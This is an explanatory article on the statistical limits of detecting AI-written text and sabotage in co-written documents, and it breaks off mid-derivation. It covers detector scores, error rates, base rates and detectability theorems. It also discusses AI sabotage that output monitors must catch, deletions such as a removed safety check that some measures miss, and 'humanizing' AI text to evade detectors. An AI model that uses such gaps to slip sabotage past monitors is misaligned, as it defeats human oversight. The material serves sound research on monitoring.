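# Limits on detecting AI text and sabotage in work written by people and AI together

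## What is an output monitor asked to find in co-written work?

AI text detection is the task of deciding, from a piece of writing alone, whether a language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) had a part in writing it. Researchers first treated this as a choice between text written entirely by a person and text written entirely by a machine. A lot of current writing is neither, because people and AI systems draft and revise the same reports, essays and programs. A mixed document is a text or program to which both a person and an AI system contributed. An output monitor is a person or program that judges finished work without seeing how it was made. Monitors of mixed documents have to work out both who wrote a passage and whether it does harm, and these two jobs are easy to confuse.

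In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG released a long report called *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. By mid-June 2026 it had withdrawn the report, and it had apparently used AI to source parts of it, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026). GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, had analysed the report and its 45 citations and found fabricated and mangled references, according to Sherman's *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (2026).

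Someone checking that report before release could have asked whether an AI system contributed at all, how much came from it, which passages it wrote, and whether anything in the report was false or harmful. The last question can be answered separately from the others. A citation to a nonexistent paper misleads readers whether a consultant or a chatbot invented it, and anyone with a library catalogue can find the error without knowing who wrote it. Proof that an AI wrote the executive summary would not show whether the summary is right. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a healthcare report for a Canadian province cited several fake studies under real researchers' names. Those citations could be identified as fake without an AI-text detector. Neither case involves an allegation of sabotage, meaning a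 harmful flaw that an AI system puts into work on purpose, and telling sabotage from ordinary error is harder still.

The authorship question that matters depends on the rule the monitor enforces. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, match three kinds of rule to three tests. A writing class that forbids AI help needs a test for any AI involvement. A journal that accepts AI polishing but rejects invented findings needs a test for AI content, even when the wording is human. A publisher that accepts AI content and cares only about the reading experience needs to detect only text that an AI produced from scratch. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, add that academic policies often allow polishing without disclosure but prohibit "humanizing", the reworking of AI text so that detectors miss it. Both practices produce mixed documents,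 so a detector that only labels them "mixed" can't distinguish permitted polishing from prohibited humanizing.

### Forms of mixture

People and AI systems can combine their work in at least five ways. Some of these ways produce a finished text with a change point, a place where authorship passes from human to AI or back.

| Form of mixture | Example | Boundary in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating passages | A programmer writes some functions and accepts an assistant's version of others | Yes, often several |
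| Human opening, AI continuation | A student writes the first paragraph and has a chatbot finish the essay | Yes, usually one |
| Human text, AI editing | An analyst pastes in a draft and asks for smoother prose | No, unless the AI adds whole passages |
| AI text, human editing | A manager rewords a generated memo | No, unless the person adds whole passages |
| AI ideas, human wording | A writer takes an argument from a chatbot and puts it in fresh sentences | No |

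*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of mixed text. In heterogeneous mixed text, each segment has one author, so every word has a correct label even if no detector can find it. In homogeneous mixed text, editing has entangled the two contributions. If an AI paraphrases a person's paragraph by replacing every word with a synonym, the words are the AI's but the ideas are still the person's, so there is no good answer to who wrote a given sentence. The homogeneous kind is probably more common. *EditLens* cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the system to modify the user's own text.

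In co-written text, authorship can change every sentence or two. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, describe a detection contest whose data included 1,447 writing sessions from a project called CoAuthor. Writers in these sessions worked on an essay, either writing on their own or asking an AI assistant for sentence suggestions, which they could accept or reject. They sometimes edited the suggestions they accepted, which blurs the boundaries between human and AI text.

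The way to measure AI involvement depends on how the text was co-written. For heterogeneous text, the natural measure is the AI share, the fraction of the document that the AI wrote. If the AI wrote 300 of 1,000 words, the AI share is 0.3. For edited text that fraction is undefined, so researchers measure the size of the change instead. *EditLens* compares the human original with the edited version and takes one minus their similarity, so an untouched text scores 0 and a heavily rewritten one approaches 1. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) takes a coarser approach and sorts texts into four classes: purely human; "low" involvement, where the AI changes only word choice and local sentence form; "high" involvement, where it also restructures the text; and fully generated.

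*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates the overall magnitude of an AI's changes to a text, S, by multiplying their scope, Q, by their intensity, M. Scope is the proportion of words that the AI affected, and intensity is the average size of the change among those words. If an AI lightly edits 80% of the words (Q = 0.8, M = 0.25), S is 0.2, and if it drastically rewrites a quarter of them (Q = 0.25, M = 0.8), S is also 0.2. A copy-edit of the whole report can therefore have the same S as a replacement of its conclusions.

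*MixDetect* assigns these values word by word. They record how much the text changed, not who wrote it, so they conflict less than they seem to with Thai and colleagues' view that such labelling is unsuitable for entangled text. During training, software aligns the original with the edited text. A preserved word gets 0, an inserted word gets 1, and a substituted word gets a value that grows with its distance in meaning from the word it replaced. Deleted words get no value because they are no longer in the text. One of the two similarity measures in *EditLens* also misses deletions, and treats an edit that only cuts text as no change. This hardly matters for judging authorship, but it could matter a good deal for detecting harm, as when an editor removes a warning or a safety check.

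Labels are even harder to assign when the AI writes first and a person edits. *Triospect* (2026) describes a careful attempt to create such data, in which five hired annotators each revised 50 AI texts by replacing words, altering syntax and reordering sentences until more than half of the original content had changed. Data for AI ideas in human wording are scarcer. Bao, Rong and colleagues built most of their examples by prompting a language model to vary its wording or to imitate a human reference text, so the wording is human-like rather than human. A person who rewrites from scratch may leave fewer traces of the AI.

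Humanized text may still carry traces of its AI origin. Li, Sheng and colleagues counted the ways texts connect their clauses, such as elaborating on a point or attributing a claim to somebody. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical proportions, AI drafts and their humanized versions averaged 0.95, while AI drafts and human texts averaged 0.84. The scores in the two groups overlap (standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.12), so this similarity hints at a text's origin but would not settle an individual case.

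### How a detector makes a score

A detector gives each passage a detector score, which is higher the more the passage looks like AI text. The detector's operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags any passage that scores above it.

Some detectors are classifiers. Developers collect passages whose origin they know and train a model to tell the groups apart. The model can be as simple as a linear classifier over a thousand short word sequences, which was one baseline in the contest that Bevendorff and colleagues ran. More often it is a language model. To build *EditLens*, Thai and colleagues took human texts from before popular chatbots arrived in 2022, had commercial AI models rewrite them under 303 different editing instructions, and measured how much each rewrite differed from its source. They then trained a language model to predict that difference from the rewrite alone, because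 a real monitor rarely has the original draft.

A classifier learns patterns in text from the models in its training data, and *Decoding the AI Pen* (Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance tends to drop on text from a different model. The choice of threshold also determines what a classifier detects. For one version of *EditLens*, the best threshold was 0.039 for separating human text from anything an AI had touched, and 0.960 for separating fully generated text from everything else. A document that scores 0.5 would be flagged under the first threshold but not the second.

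Zero-shot detectors need no labelled examples. They use an existing language model to measure how predictable a passage is. At every position in the text, the model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a model gives 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden" and 0.11 to "Donald" after the word "President". According to *TempTest*, three quantities calculated from these probabilities dominate the field: log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the tokens that actually occur), log rank (the logarithm of those tokens' positions in the model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least likely) and entropy (how uncertain the model is about the next token).

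Raw predictability is a poor guide, since a standard legal clause is predictable whoever typed it. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, got round this by comparing a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. AI text tends to sit near a local peak of the model's probability, so most small changes make it less likely, whereas changes to human text can go either way. The method needed about a hundred rewrites of each passage. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the rewrites with a cheaper comparison that works in three steps:

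1. At each position, keep the preceding text as it stands and find which other tokens the model might have put there.
2. Compute the log probability of the actual tokens, and the mean and spread of the log probability across the alternatives.
3. Subtract the mean and divide by the spread.

In symbols, the score of a passage x is

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where log p(x) is the log probability of the passage, μ is the average log probability of passages made from the alternative tokens, and σ is their standard deviation. In the 2023 tests, human passages scored near 0 and AI passages near 3.

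A simple example shows how a score of 3 can arise. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible words at every position in a 200-word passage. A writer who follows those odds uses the most likely word about 120 times, the second 60 times and the third 20 times, and scores about 0. A writer who slightly favors the most likely word, with counts of 140, 48 and 12, scores about 2.9. The same preference over 50 words gives 1.4. Length helps because a faint preference adds up faster than chance variation does. *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a per-token average of the same quantity, whose random variation shrinks as the passage grows.

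The writer who scored 0 in the example could have been an AI, although the test assumes that AI text scores above zero. If an AI drew its words at random from the scoring model's own probabilities, the numerator would average zero, because μ is by definition the mean for words drawn that way. To score above zero on average, a writer must favour likely words more strongly than those probabilities do. AI systems often do, because common generation settings make likely words even likelier or exclude unlikely ones, but this isn't guaranteed.

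### Error rates and distances

At a given threshold, a detector has a false positive rate, which is the fraction of human-written items it flags, and a true positive rate, or power, which is the fraction of AI-written items it flags. A detector that flags 10 of 1,000 human essays and 900 of 1,000 AI essays has a false positive rate of 1% and a power of 90%. The same definitions apply to a monitor that looks for sabotage, with "harmless" and "sabotaged" in place of "human-written" and "AI-written".

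Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first rate against the second as the threshold moves. On stories by an early ChatGPT model, *Fast-DetectGPT* caught 87% at a false positive rate of 1% and 98% at a rate of 10%, which gives two points on one curve. These figures don't measure accuracy on newer systems or mixed documents.

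The AUROC, the area under that curve, summarizes it in a single number. It equals the chance that a random AI item scores higher than a random human item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three AI passages score 3, 2 and 0.5, and three human passages score 1, 0 and −1. The AI passage scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss almost all AI documents at a low false positive rate. For example, a detector would have an AUROC of 0.75 if it scored half of AI documents higher than any human document and gave the other half the same distribution of scores as human documents. It would catch about 50% of AI documents at a 1% false positive rate. A second detector, which scored AI documents just like the higher-scoring half of human documents, would also have an AUROC of 0.75 but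 would catch only 2% at that false positive rate. For this reason, many researchers, including Li, Sheng and colleagues, also report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

The remaining definitions describe the texts themselves and apply to any detector. Suppose that people who want to open a sentence with a contrast choose "But" 50% of the time, "However" 30% and "Yet" 20%, while an AI system chooses "But" 20% of the time, "However" 60% and "Yet" 20%.

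The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Here "However" has a ratio of 0.6/0.3 = 2 in favour of the AI, "But" has 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and "Yet" has 1, which favours neither. Ratios from independent observations multiply, so two uses of "However" and one of "But" give 2 × 2 × 0.4 = 1.6, which is very weak evidence for the AI. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate has more power than one that flags the items with the highest likelihood ratios. Nobody can compute the true ratio for a real report, because nobody has the full distribution of human reports, so detector scores are used instead.

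Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the example, the event is "the sentence opens with 'However'", and the distance is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when one of the two hypotheses is true. If the AI is writing, it is 0.2 × ln 0.4 + 0.6 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln 1, or about 0.23. If the person is writing and the ratio is inverted to match, it is about 0.25, so the direction has to be stated. KL divergence adds up over independent choices, so ten such openings give about 2.3 when the AI is writing. Total variation distance does not add up this way because it never exceeds 1. The two measures can also differ greatly for rare events. If one AI document in a hundred contains a phrase that no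 person would ever write, and the documents are otherwise alike, the total variation distance is only 0.01, but the KL divergence when the AI is writing is infinite.

### What a flag is worth

The probability that a flagged document is AI-written cannot be calculated from these quantities alone, because it also depends on the base rate. The base rate is the proportion of AI-written documents among all the documents the monitor checks.

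Suppose a detector with 90% power and a 1% false positive rate checks 1,000 documents. If 10% of the documents are AI-written, it flags 90 of those 100 and, by mistake, 9 of the 900 human ones, so about 91% of its flags are right. If only 1% are AI-written, the same detector flags 9 of those 10 and about 10 of the 990 human ones, so only about 48% of its flags are right. To get back to 91% at the lower base rate, its operator would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.09% without losing power.

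The likelihood ratio gives the same result more quickly. A flag is 0.90/0.01 = 90 times as likely for an AI-written document as for a human-written one. Multiplying the starting odds by 90 turns odds of 1 to 9 into 10 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 into 10 to 11.

The base rate also depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. In an office where half of all reports have had some AI help, a flag for "any AI use" from a detector with these error rates would be right about 99% of the time, but readers would learn almost nothing new from it. Sabotage is far rarer. If one program in 10,000 contains it, a monitor with 90% power and a 1% false positive rate will raise about 100 false alarms and have a 10% chance of missing the real case.

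## How well can any detector tell human text from AI text?

A better detector would lower error rates like these, but some texts could have come from either a person or an AI system, and no analysis of their words can settle which. The more common such texts are, the less accurate even the best possible detector will be. Researchers have proved theorems based on this observation, and two of the best known seem to contradict each other. One limits how accurate any detector can be, while the other shows that detection is almost always possible.

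### The ceiling for a single text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit from the total variation distance between human text and AI text, written T here. The derivation takes three steps:

1. At any threshold, "the detector flags this text" is an event. Its probability is the power when an AI wrote the text and the false positive rate when a person did. T is the largest difference in probability that any event can show, so power minus false positive rate is at most T.
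2. Power is a probability, so it can't exceed 1 either. At a false positive rate of x, power is therefore at most x + T or 1, whichever is smaller.
3. The AUROC is the area under the curve of power against false positive rate. The highest curve that step 2 allows starts at a power of T, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area above it is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − T, so its size is (1 − T)²/2.

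Subtracting the triangle from the whole square gives

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − T)²/2 = 1/2 + T − T²/2

If T is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. If T is 0.3, the maximum AUROC is 0.755, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 31% of AI texts.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) expresses the same limit as an average error. Suppose that people and AI systems each write half of the texts. The best guess for any text is the source more likely to produce it, and this guess is wrong when the other source wrote it. Adding up the chances of these errors over all possible texts gives an average error of (1 − T)/2.

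| T | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible power at a 1% false positive rate | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 31% | 35% |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 56% | 22.5% |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 90% | 5.5% |

The last row shows the standard that Sadasivan and colleagues suggest for plagiarism cases, where a false accusation does serious harm. A detector can catch 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones only if the two kinds of text overlap by no more than 11%. Error-free detection requires T to equal 1, which means the AI could never produce a text that a person might write.

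These are ceilings, and the best detector may fall well short of them. In the earlier example of sentence openings, people choose "However" 30% of the time and the AI 60%, and T is 0.3. A detector that sees one opening and flags every "However" has 60% power and a 30% false positive rate, so the gap between them is T. To lower its false positive rate to 1%, it would have to flag only one "However" in thirty, chosen at random, and its power would be 2%, while the ceiling is 31%. The best detector here has an AUROC of 0.68, compared with a ceiling of 0.755.

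Sadasivan and colleagues show that, for some distributions of AI text, a detector can reach the ceiling at every false positive rate. For T = 0.3, this would happen if 30% of AI texts took forms that no person ever uses, 30% of human texts took forms that the AI never uses, and both sources produced each of the remaining texts equally often. A detector could then catch 30% of AI texts with no false positives. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, state that a detector based on the likelihood ratio reaches the ceiling for every pair of distributions. Their proof establishes this only for the threshold where the ratio is 1, and the example of sentence openings shows that it fails at others. So a small T rules out good detection, but a moderately large T does not guarantee that a detector can catch a useful share of AI texts at a low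 false positive rate.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised a technical objection to the bound, which Sadasivan and colleagues answer in an appendix. Computers usually make "random" choices with a formula that starts from a short number called a seed. For a given prompt, an AI system can therefore produce only as many texts as there are seeds, and a person would almost never write one of them. Strictly speaking, T is then close to 1 and the bound is useless. But a detector could exploit this only by working out which texts some seed would produce, and with a good random-number formula no feasible computation does that noticeably better than guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues prove that the original bound still holds, apart from a negligible correction, for any detector that runs in a practical amount of time, with T calculated as if the choices were truly random. A detector that knew the seed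 would not be subject to this limit, and some watermarks rely on a similar kind of secret.

The derivation doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so the same inequality limits a monitor that tries to separate sabotaged programs from harmless ones. Here T is the distance between those two kinds of program. That distance could be large when the distance between human and AI code is small, or the other way round.

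### More samples from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a monitor often has more than one text to examine. Someone who suspects that a bot runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are all independent draws from the same source, small differences add up, and detection becomes possible whenever T is above zero.

Their proof reduces detection to counting. By the definition of T, there is some feature that AI texts have more often than human texts, and the difference in probability is T. (If the feature is more common in human texts, its absence will do.) Say a human text has it with probability p and an AI text with probability p + T. The monitor collects n texts, counts how many have the feature, and decides that an AI wrote them if the fraction is above p + T/2. A wrong decision then requires chance to push the fraction at least T/2 away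 from its expected value. A standard result called the Chernoff bound limits the probability of this, for either kind of error, to

exp(−nT²/2)

With sentence openings, the feature is "However", p is 0.3 and T is 0.3. Given 100 independent openings, the monitor flags the writer if more than 45 are "However", and each error rate is at most about 1.1%. If T were 0.1, the same guarantee would take 900 openings, and if T were 0.01 it would take 90,000. The number of samples grows as 1/T², so a distance one-tenth the size needs a hundred times as many. (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, call this growth exponential, but their formula is the same inverse square.)

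Chakraborty and colleagues present this number as required, but their proof shows only that it is enough. Some differences can be detected with far fewer samples. If one AI document in a hundred contains a phrase that no person would ever write, T is 0.01, but about 460 documents give a 99% chance of seeing the phrase at least once, and one occurrence is enough to identify the source as AI. The inverse square applies to the harder and probably more typical case, in which people and AI systems use all the same expressions at slightly different rates.

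The idea that longer text gives more evidence is older than ChatGPT. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) treats detection as a statistical test on n tokens. If the false positive rate is held fixed and tokens are independent, the rate of missed AI text falls roughly as exp(−nD), where D is the KL divergence per token when a person is writing. In the example of sentence openings, D is 0.25, so in the long run each extra opening multiplies the miss rate by about 0.78. The paper also points out that D is the part of a language model's prediction error that a perfect model of human writing would not have. Training a model to predict human text better therefore makes its output harder to detect, at least when the model writes by sampling from its own predictions.

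The ceiling and the reply are both correct because they apply T to different amounts of text. T is 0.3 for one sentence opening, 0.39 for two independent openings together, and at least 0.97 for a hundred. The inequality of Sadasivan and colleagues holds in all three cases, but with a hundred openings the ceiling is so close to 1 that it has no practical effect. The disagreement is therefore about how much evidence a monitor can expect to have. If T already describes a complete essay, the reply helps only a monitor that can get more essays from the same source.

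Whether a detector can get many samples from one source depends on the job. Sadasivan and colleagues object that a teacher can't ask a student to write an assignment several times, and that a person may write some of a bot's posts, so the posts don't all come from one source. Ghosal and colleagues, whose team includes most of the researchers behind the optimistic result, also say that the amount of text available from a single source depends on the application. An office that checks one AI-assisted team's work over a year has many documents, but probably not from one unchanging source. A document that mixes human and AI text is harder still to judge, because the human passages dilute the evidence.

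When texts keep arriving from one source, a monitor does not have to decide in advance how many to examine. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) describes a test in which the monitor places a hypothetical bet on each new text. The bets are fair if the source is human, but the winnings grow quickly if the texts keep looking machine-made. Once the winnings pass a set level, the monitor declares the source an AI. The method keeps the chance of ever labelling a human source as AI below a chosen limit, and it will eventually detect an AI source. Both guarantees assume a detector score whose average differs between human and AI text.

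Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether extra samples help a detector tell news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs from imitations by GPT-2, a small 2019 model. A simple word-counting classifier that saw one passage at a time had an AUROC of 0.73. A version trained on pairs of passages from the same source reached 0.97. An improvement fits the theory, but one this large is surprising. If the scores followed bell curves, combining two independent passages would raise an AUROC of 0.73 to only about 0.81, so something other than the second sample, such as the new training setup, probably contributed.

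### Are the sentences of one document independent?

Most monitors have only one document to judge. It may contain hundreds of sentences, and if each counted as an independent sample, the optimistic theorem would apply to any long report. Chakraborty and colleagues encourage this reading by describing n as the number of sentences. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that sentences in one document are often correlated. Measurements of detector scores also show correlation, at least at the level of tokens.

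*Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) proves a limit on how much the score can change from one token to the next, and finds that in a set of essays, two tokens' scores differ more the farther apart the tokens are. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) reports the same pattern in news text and Chinese text. An unusually predictable token tends to have predictable neighbours, so each neighbour adds less evidence than the first token.

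If the dependence between tokens fades with distance, detection takes more text but is still possible. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) models this with an effective sample size, the number of independent tokens that would carry as much information as the text, which it takes to be a fixed fraction of the text's length. If the fraction is a quarter, 1,000 tokens count as 250. In one of its examples, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80% power, up from the 200 it started with.

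Some dependence between sentences doesn't fade with distance, because every sentence in a document shares a writer, a topic and a purpose. Suppose an essay has 40 sentences and the scores of any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, however far apart they are. The average score then varies as much from essay to essay as an average over about 8 independent sentences would. Doubling the length raises that number to only about 9, and it never exceeds 10, however long the essay is. A correlation too weak to notice between any two sentences can therefore limit how much evidence a detector can get from a long document.

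Chakraborty and colleagues offer a second theorem for dependent sentences. It assumes that the text divides into independent blocks, and that each sentence within a block leans towards the average of the sentences before it, with a strength between 0 (independence) and 1. They conclude that detection is still possible for any T above zero, but the proof works only if the dependence is weak compared with T. When the whole document is one block, the strength has to stay below about T/2. If T for a single sentence is 0.1, the strength must be below 0.05, or the theorem guarantees nothing at any length. A long report with many unrelated chapters suits the theorem better, because a monitor could compare sentences from different chapters, although even those may be dependent if they share a writer.

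Dependence between words can also help a detector, because two sources might use every word equally often but combine words differently. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated the best possible AUROC as 0.58 from single words and 0.97 from sequences of up to six words. Some of this increase is probably an artefact of small samples. They had 500 human and 500 AI passages from each collection, and most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample that size. Two sets of human passages would also share few such sequences, so they would look very different by the same measure.

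In the same experiments, existing detectors improved with text length, from an AUROC of around 0.5 on the shortest passages to around 0.9 on longer ones. In theory, according to Schnell, lengthening a text never makes the best detector worse, because the detector could ignore the addition. But its error need not approach zero, and guaranteeing that it does would require further assumptions about how human and AI writing differ as the text goes on.

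### When the monitor doesn't know how the person writes

Both theorems assume a single distribution of human text and a single distribution of AI text. Schnell doubts that a single distribution of human text exists. A mathematician proving a lemma and a novelist on a fifteenth draft do not write from the same distribution, and AI text also varies with the model, the prompt and later editing. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) works out the consequences for a university that has to judge a single essay from a student whose normal writing it doesn't know.

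A null hypothesis is the default assumption that a statistical test tries to reject. For an AI detector, it is that a person wrote the text. A null hypothesis is simple if it specifies a single distribution (for example, "this essay comes from the distribution of human essays") and composite if it covers many. "This student wrote the essay, in whatever way this student writes" is composite because every student has a different distribution and the university doesn't know this student's. To be fair to every student, the detector has to keep its false positive rate low for each of those distributions, including the ones closest to AI text.

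More text can make this problem worse. Suppose one person opens 60% of sentences with "However", just as the AI does. The counting test described above, with 100 openings and a cut-off of 45, would flag this person about 99.8% of the time. The openings do differ from the average human rate, but a person still wrote them. The test's 1.1% error guarantee was for people who open 30% of their sentences with "However". The betting method has the same weakness if its human average comes from other people's writing.

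Garland derives three results from the inequality in the first step of the AUROC proof. Applied to a single writer, it means that if the person's writing is within a distance δ of AI text, the detector's power and its false positive rate on that person's writing can differ by at most δ.

The first result concerns the average. Let a fraction π of writers lie within δ of AI text. Each of them faces a false positive rate of at least the detector's power minus δ. Even if the detector never flags anyone else, the average false positive rate over all writers satisfies

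average false positive rate ≥ π × (power − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within 0.05 of AI text and the detector has 80% power. The average false positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%, or about 750 false accusations if 10,000 students each submit an honest essay. All 750 could fall on the 1,000 students who write that close to AI text, in which case the detector would flag three-quarters of them. To lower the average false positive rate to 1%, the university would have to accept a power of no more than 15%.

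An overall AUROC can hide this. With the same 10% of students whose writing is close to AI text, a detector that separated everyone else's writing from AI text perfectly could have an AUROC of about 0.95 across all students. A vendor could honestly advertise that figure, but it would give a student in that 10% no protection.

Garland's second result concerns a university that wants to protect every individual. If no writer may face a false positive rate above α, then

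power ≤ α + δ*

where δ* is the distance between AI text and the nearest human writer. With α at 1% and δ* at 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. This is a very demanding rule, because one person who writes like the AI is enough to weaken the detector for everybody. The larger and more varied the population, the likelier it is to include such a person.

The third result concerns groups, such as students writing in a second language, instead of individuals, whose distributions nobody can observe. If T is the distance between a group's pooled essays and AI text, the group's average false positive rate is at least the detector's power minus T. For example, a detector with 80% power would wrongly flag at least 40% of the honest essays from a group with a T of 0.4. Garland offers this as an explanation for a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly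 flagged most of a set of essays by non-native English writers. That is possible, but a badly designed detector could produce the same pattern for a group whose writing is far from AI text.

The numbers in Garland's first two examples are illustrative. Nobody has measured what fraction of students write within 0.05 of AI text. Garland chose the values for the first example to give error rates close to those other researchers had reported, so the match is not evidence for the theory. Garland argues that the values are plausible, partly on the grounds that the distance for the whole population is an upper limit on the distance for students whose writing overlaps with AI text. This step is doubtful because a group of writers can be close to AI text even if no single member is. If half of a group opens 90% of sentences with "However" and the other half 30%, the group as a whole does so 60% of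 the time, the same rate as the AI in the example, but each member differs from the AI by 0.3.

Garland describes the diversity of writers as a problem logically independent of the quality of AI models. This problem would indeed remain if models stopped improving today, and no better detector could remove it. But it does depend on what the models write. If an AI wrote in a style that no human shared, its text would be very different from every student's, and all three limits would be too weak to matter.

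Chakraborty and colleagues see the same diversity as a reason for optimism. They suggest that people write in so many ways that a language model will hardly ever match the human distribution exactly, which leaves some difference for a detector to use. Garland argues that some of those people will nevertheless write much as the model does. The two claims are compatible, because Chakraborty's is about the whole population and Garland's is about the people whose writing is closest to the AI's. The overall difference can help someone estimate how many of 10,000 essays came from AI systems, but anyone deciding whether to accuse a particular student has to consider that the student may be one of the people who write like the model.

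### Using a person's earlier writing

The obvious remedy is to learn how the person writes. Garland recommends that universities build writing profiles from several submissions, which replace the composite null hypothesis with one that is at least partly known. Researchers in authorship verification, who test whether a named person wrote a disputed text, have long found this much harder without samples of that person's work. AI detection is easier than their usual problem in one respect, because a monitor can generate as much AI text as needed for comparison.

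The group with two habits of using "However" shows how a profile helps. One opening from an unknown member gives a monitor no evidence of whether a person or the AI wrote it, because the pool and the AI use the word equally often. If the monitor has a profile showing that this member normally opens 90% of sentences with "However", any other opening is evidence that the AI wrote the sentence, because such openings occur 10% of the time when the person is writing and 40% when the AI is.

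A profile doesn't move anyone's writing further from AI text, though. If a student's distribution is within 0.05 of AI text's, power on a single essay can't exceed the false positive rate by more than 0.05, however well the monitor knows the student's style. A profile does let the monitor set a useful threshold for writers who are far from AI text and rely on other evidence for those who are close. This removes much of the limit that Garland's second result places on detection for everyone to protect the writer closest to AI text.

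The earlier samples also have to be the person's own work and comparable to the text in question. A student writes differently in a lab report than in a personal essay, and may improve over a year. Recent samples may already contain AI text, which the monitor would then treat as normal for that person. Older samples are less likely to contain AI text, but they are a poorer guide to how the person writes now.

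An easier option is to narrow the null hypothesis to a type of text. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) describes a detector whose scores for human writing vary substantially between categories, so the user picks one of eight categories for each new text. The detector then compares the text's score with those of known human texts. This can control the false positive rate for an average writer in the category, but the rate could still be much higher for a writer who is unusual for that category.

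Changing the assignment may also make detection easier. Garland expects students and AI systems to write more alike when summarizing a set article in 500 words, and most students to write less like the AI when reflecting on personal experience. Garland argues this without measuring it. If the argument is right, routine business documents would be among the hardest to judge, because they follow templates and avoid personal detail.

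### The theorems leave the distance open

These results show how well a detector could do for a given value of T, but they don't give the value of T for current AI systems and real human writing. Values of 0.1 and 0.9 are both compatible with the mathematics.

T cannot be measured directly because it depends on the probability of every possible text under both sources. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could write 50,000³⁰⁰ different texts of 300 tokens, a number with about 1,400 digits. Sadasivan and colleagues used two simplified cases instead. In one, they invented a toy language with texts three tokens long, trained small neural networks on it and calculated T exactly. In the other, they sorted the vocabulary of real text into five groups, replaced each token with the label of its group, and compared web pages with the output of four sizes of GPT-2. T fell as the models grew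 in both cases. But treating thousands of different tokens as the same hides most of the differences between two texts, so the true distances for GPT-2 could have been much larger than the estimates. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their pessimistic conclusion assumes that more advanced models come closer to human text.

A detector's accuracy sets a lower limit on T but no upper limit. Garland notes that if a detector is right a fraction a of the time on equal numbers of human and AI texts, then T is at least 2a − 1. Accuracy of 90% on a large enough sample shows that T is at least 0.8 for texts of that kind. Accuracy of 55% shows only that T is at least 0.1. The texts might be nearly identical, or the detector might be missing something that a better one would find. Even many failed detectors can't prove that the two kinds of text are close, so it is hard to establish whether the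 distance is shrinking as models improve.

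## Is AI text becoming indistinguishable from human text?

Language models first learn to write by predicting human text, and as they get better at this, their text seems to become harder to detect. But most people use assistants, which developers train further to be helpful, and this training gives their writing a recognizable style. Human writing is changing too, partly because people pick up words from AI systems.

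### Better prediction should bring AI text closer

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the actual next token. Developers train the model to minimize its average loss.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, set out how this loss relates to the KL divergence between the training text and the model's text. For documents of n tokens,

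n × L = H + KL

where L is the average loss per token and H is the entropy of the training text, meaning the unpredictability that even a perfect model could not remove. Training a model can't change H, so any reduction in loss reduces the KL divergence. The divergence reaches zero only when the model gives every document exactly the probability it has in the training text.

Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance T:

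T ≤ √(KL/2)

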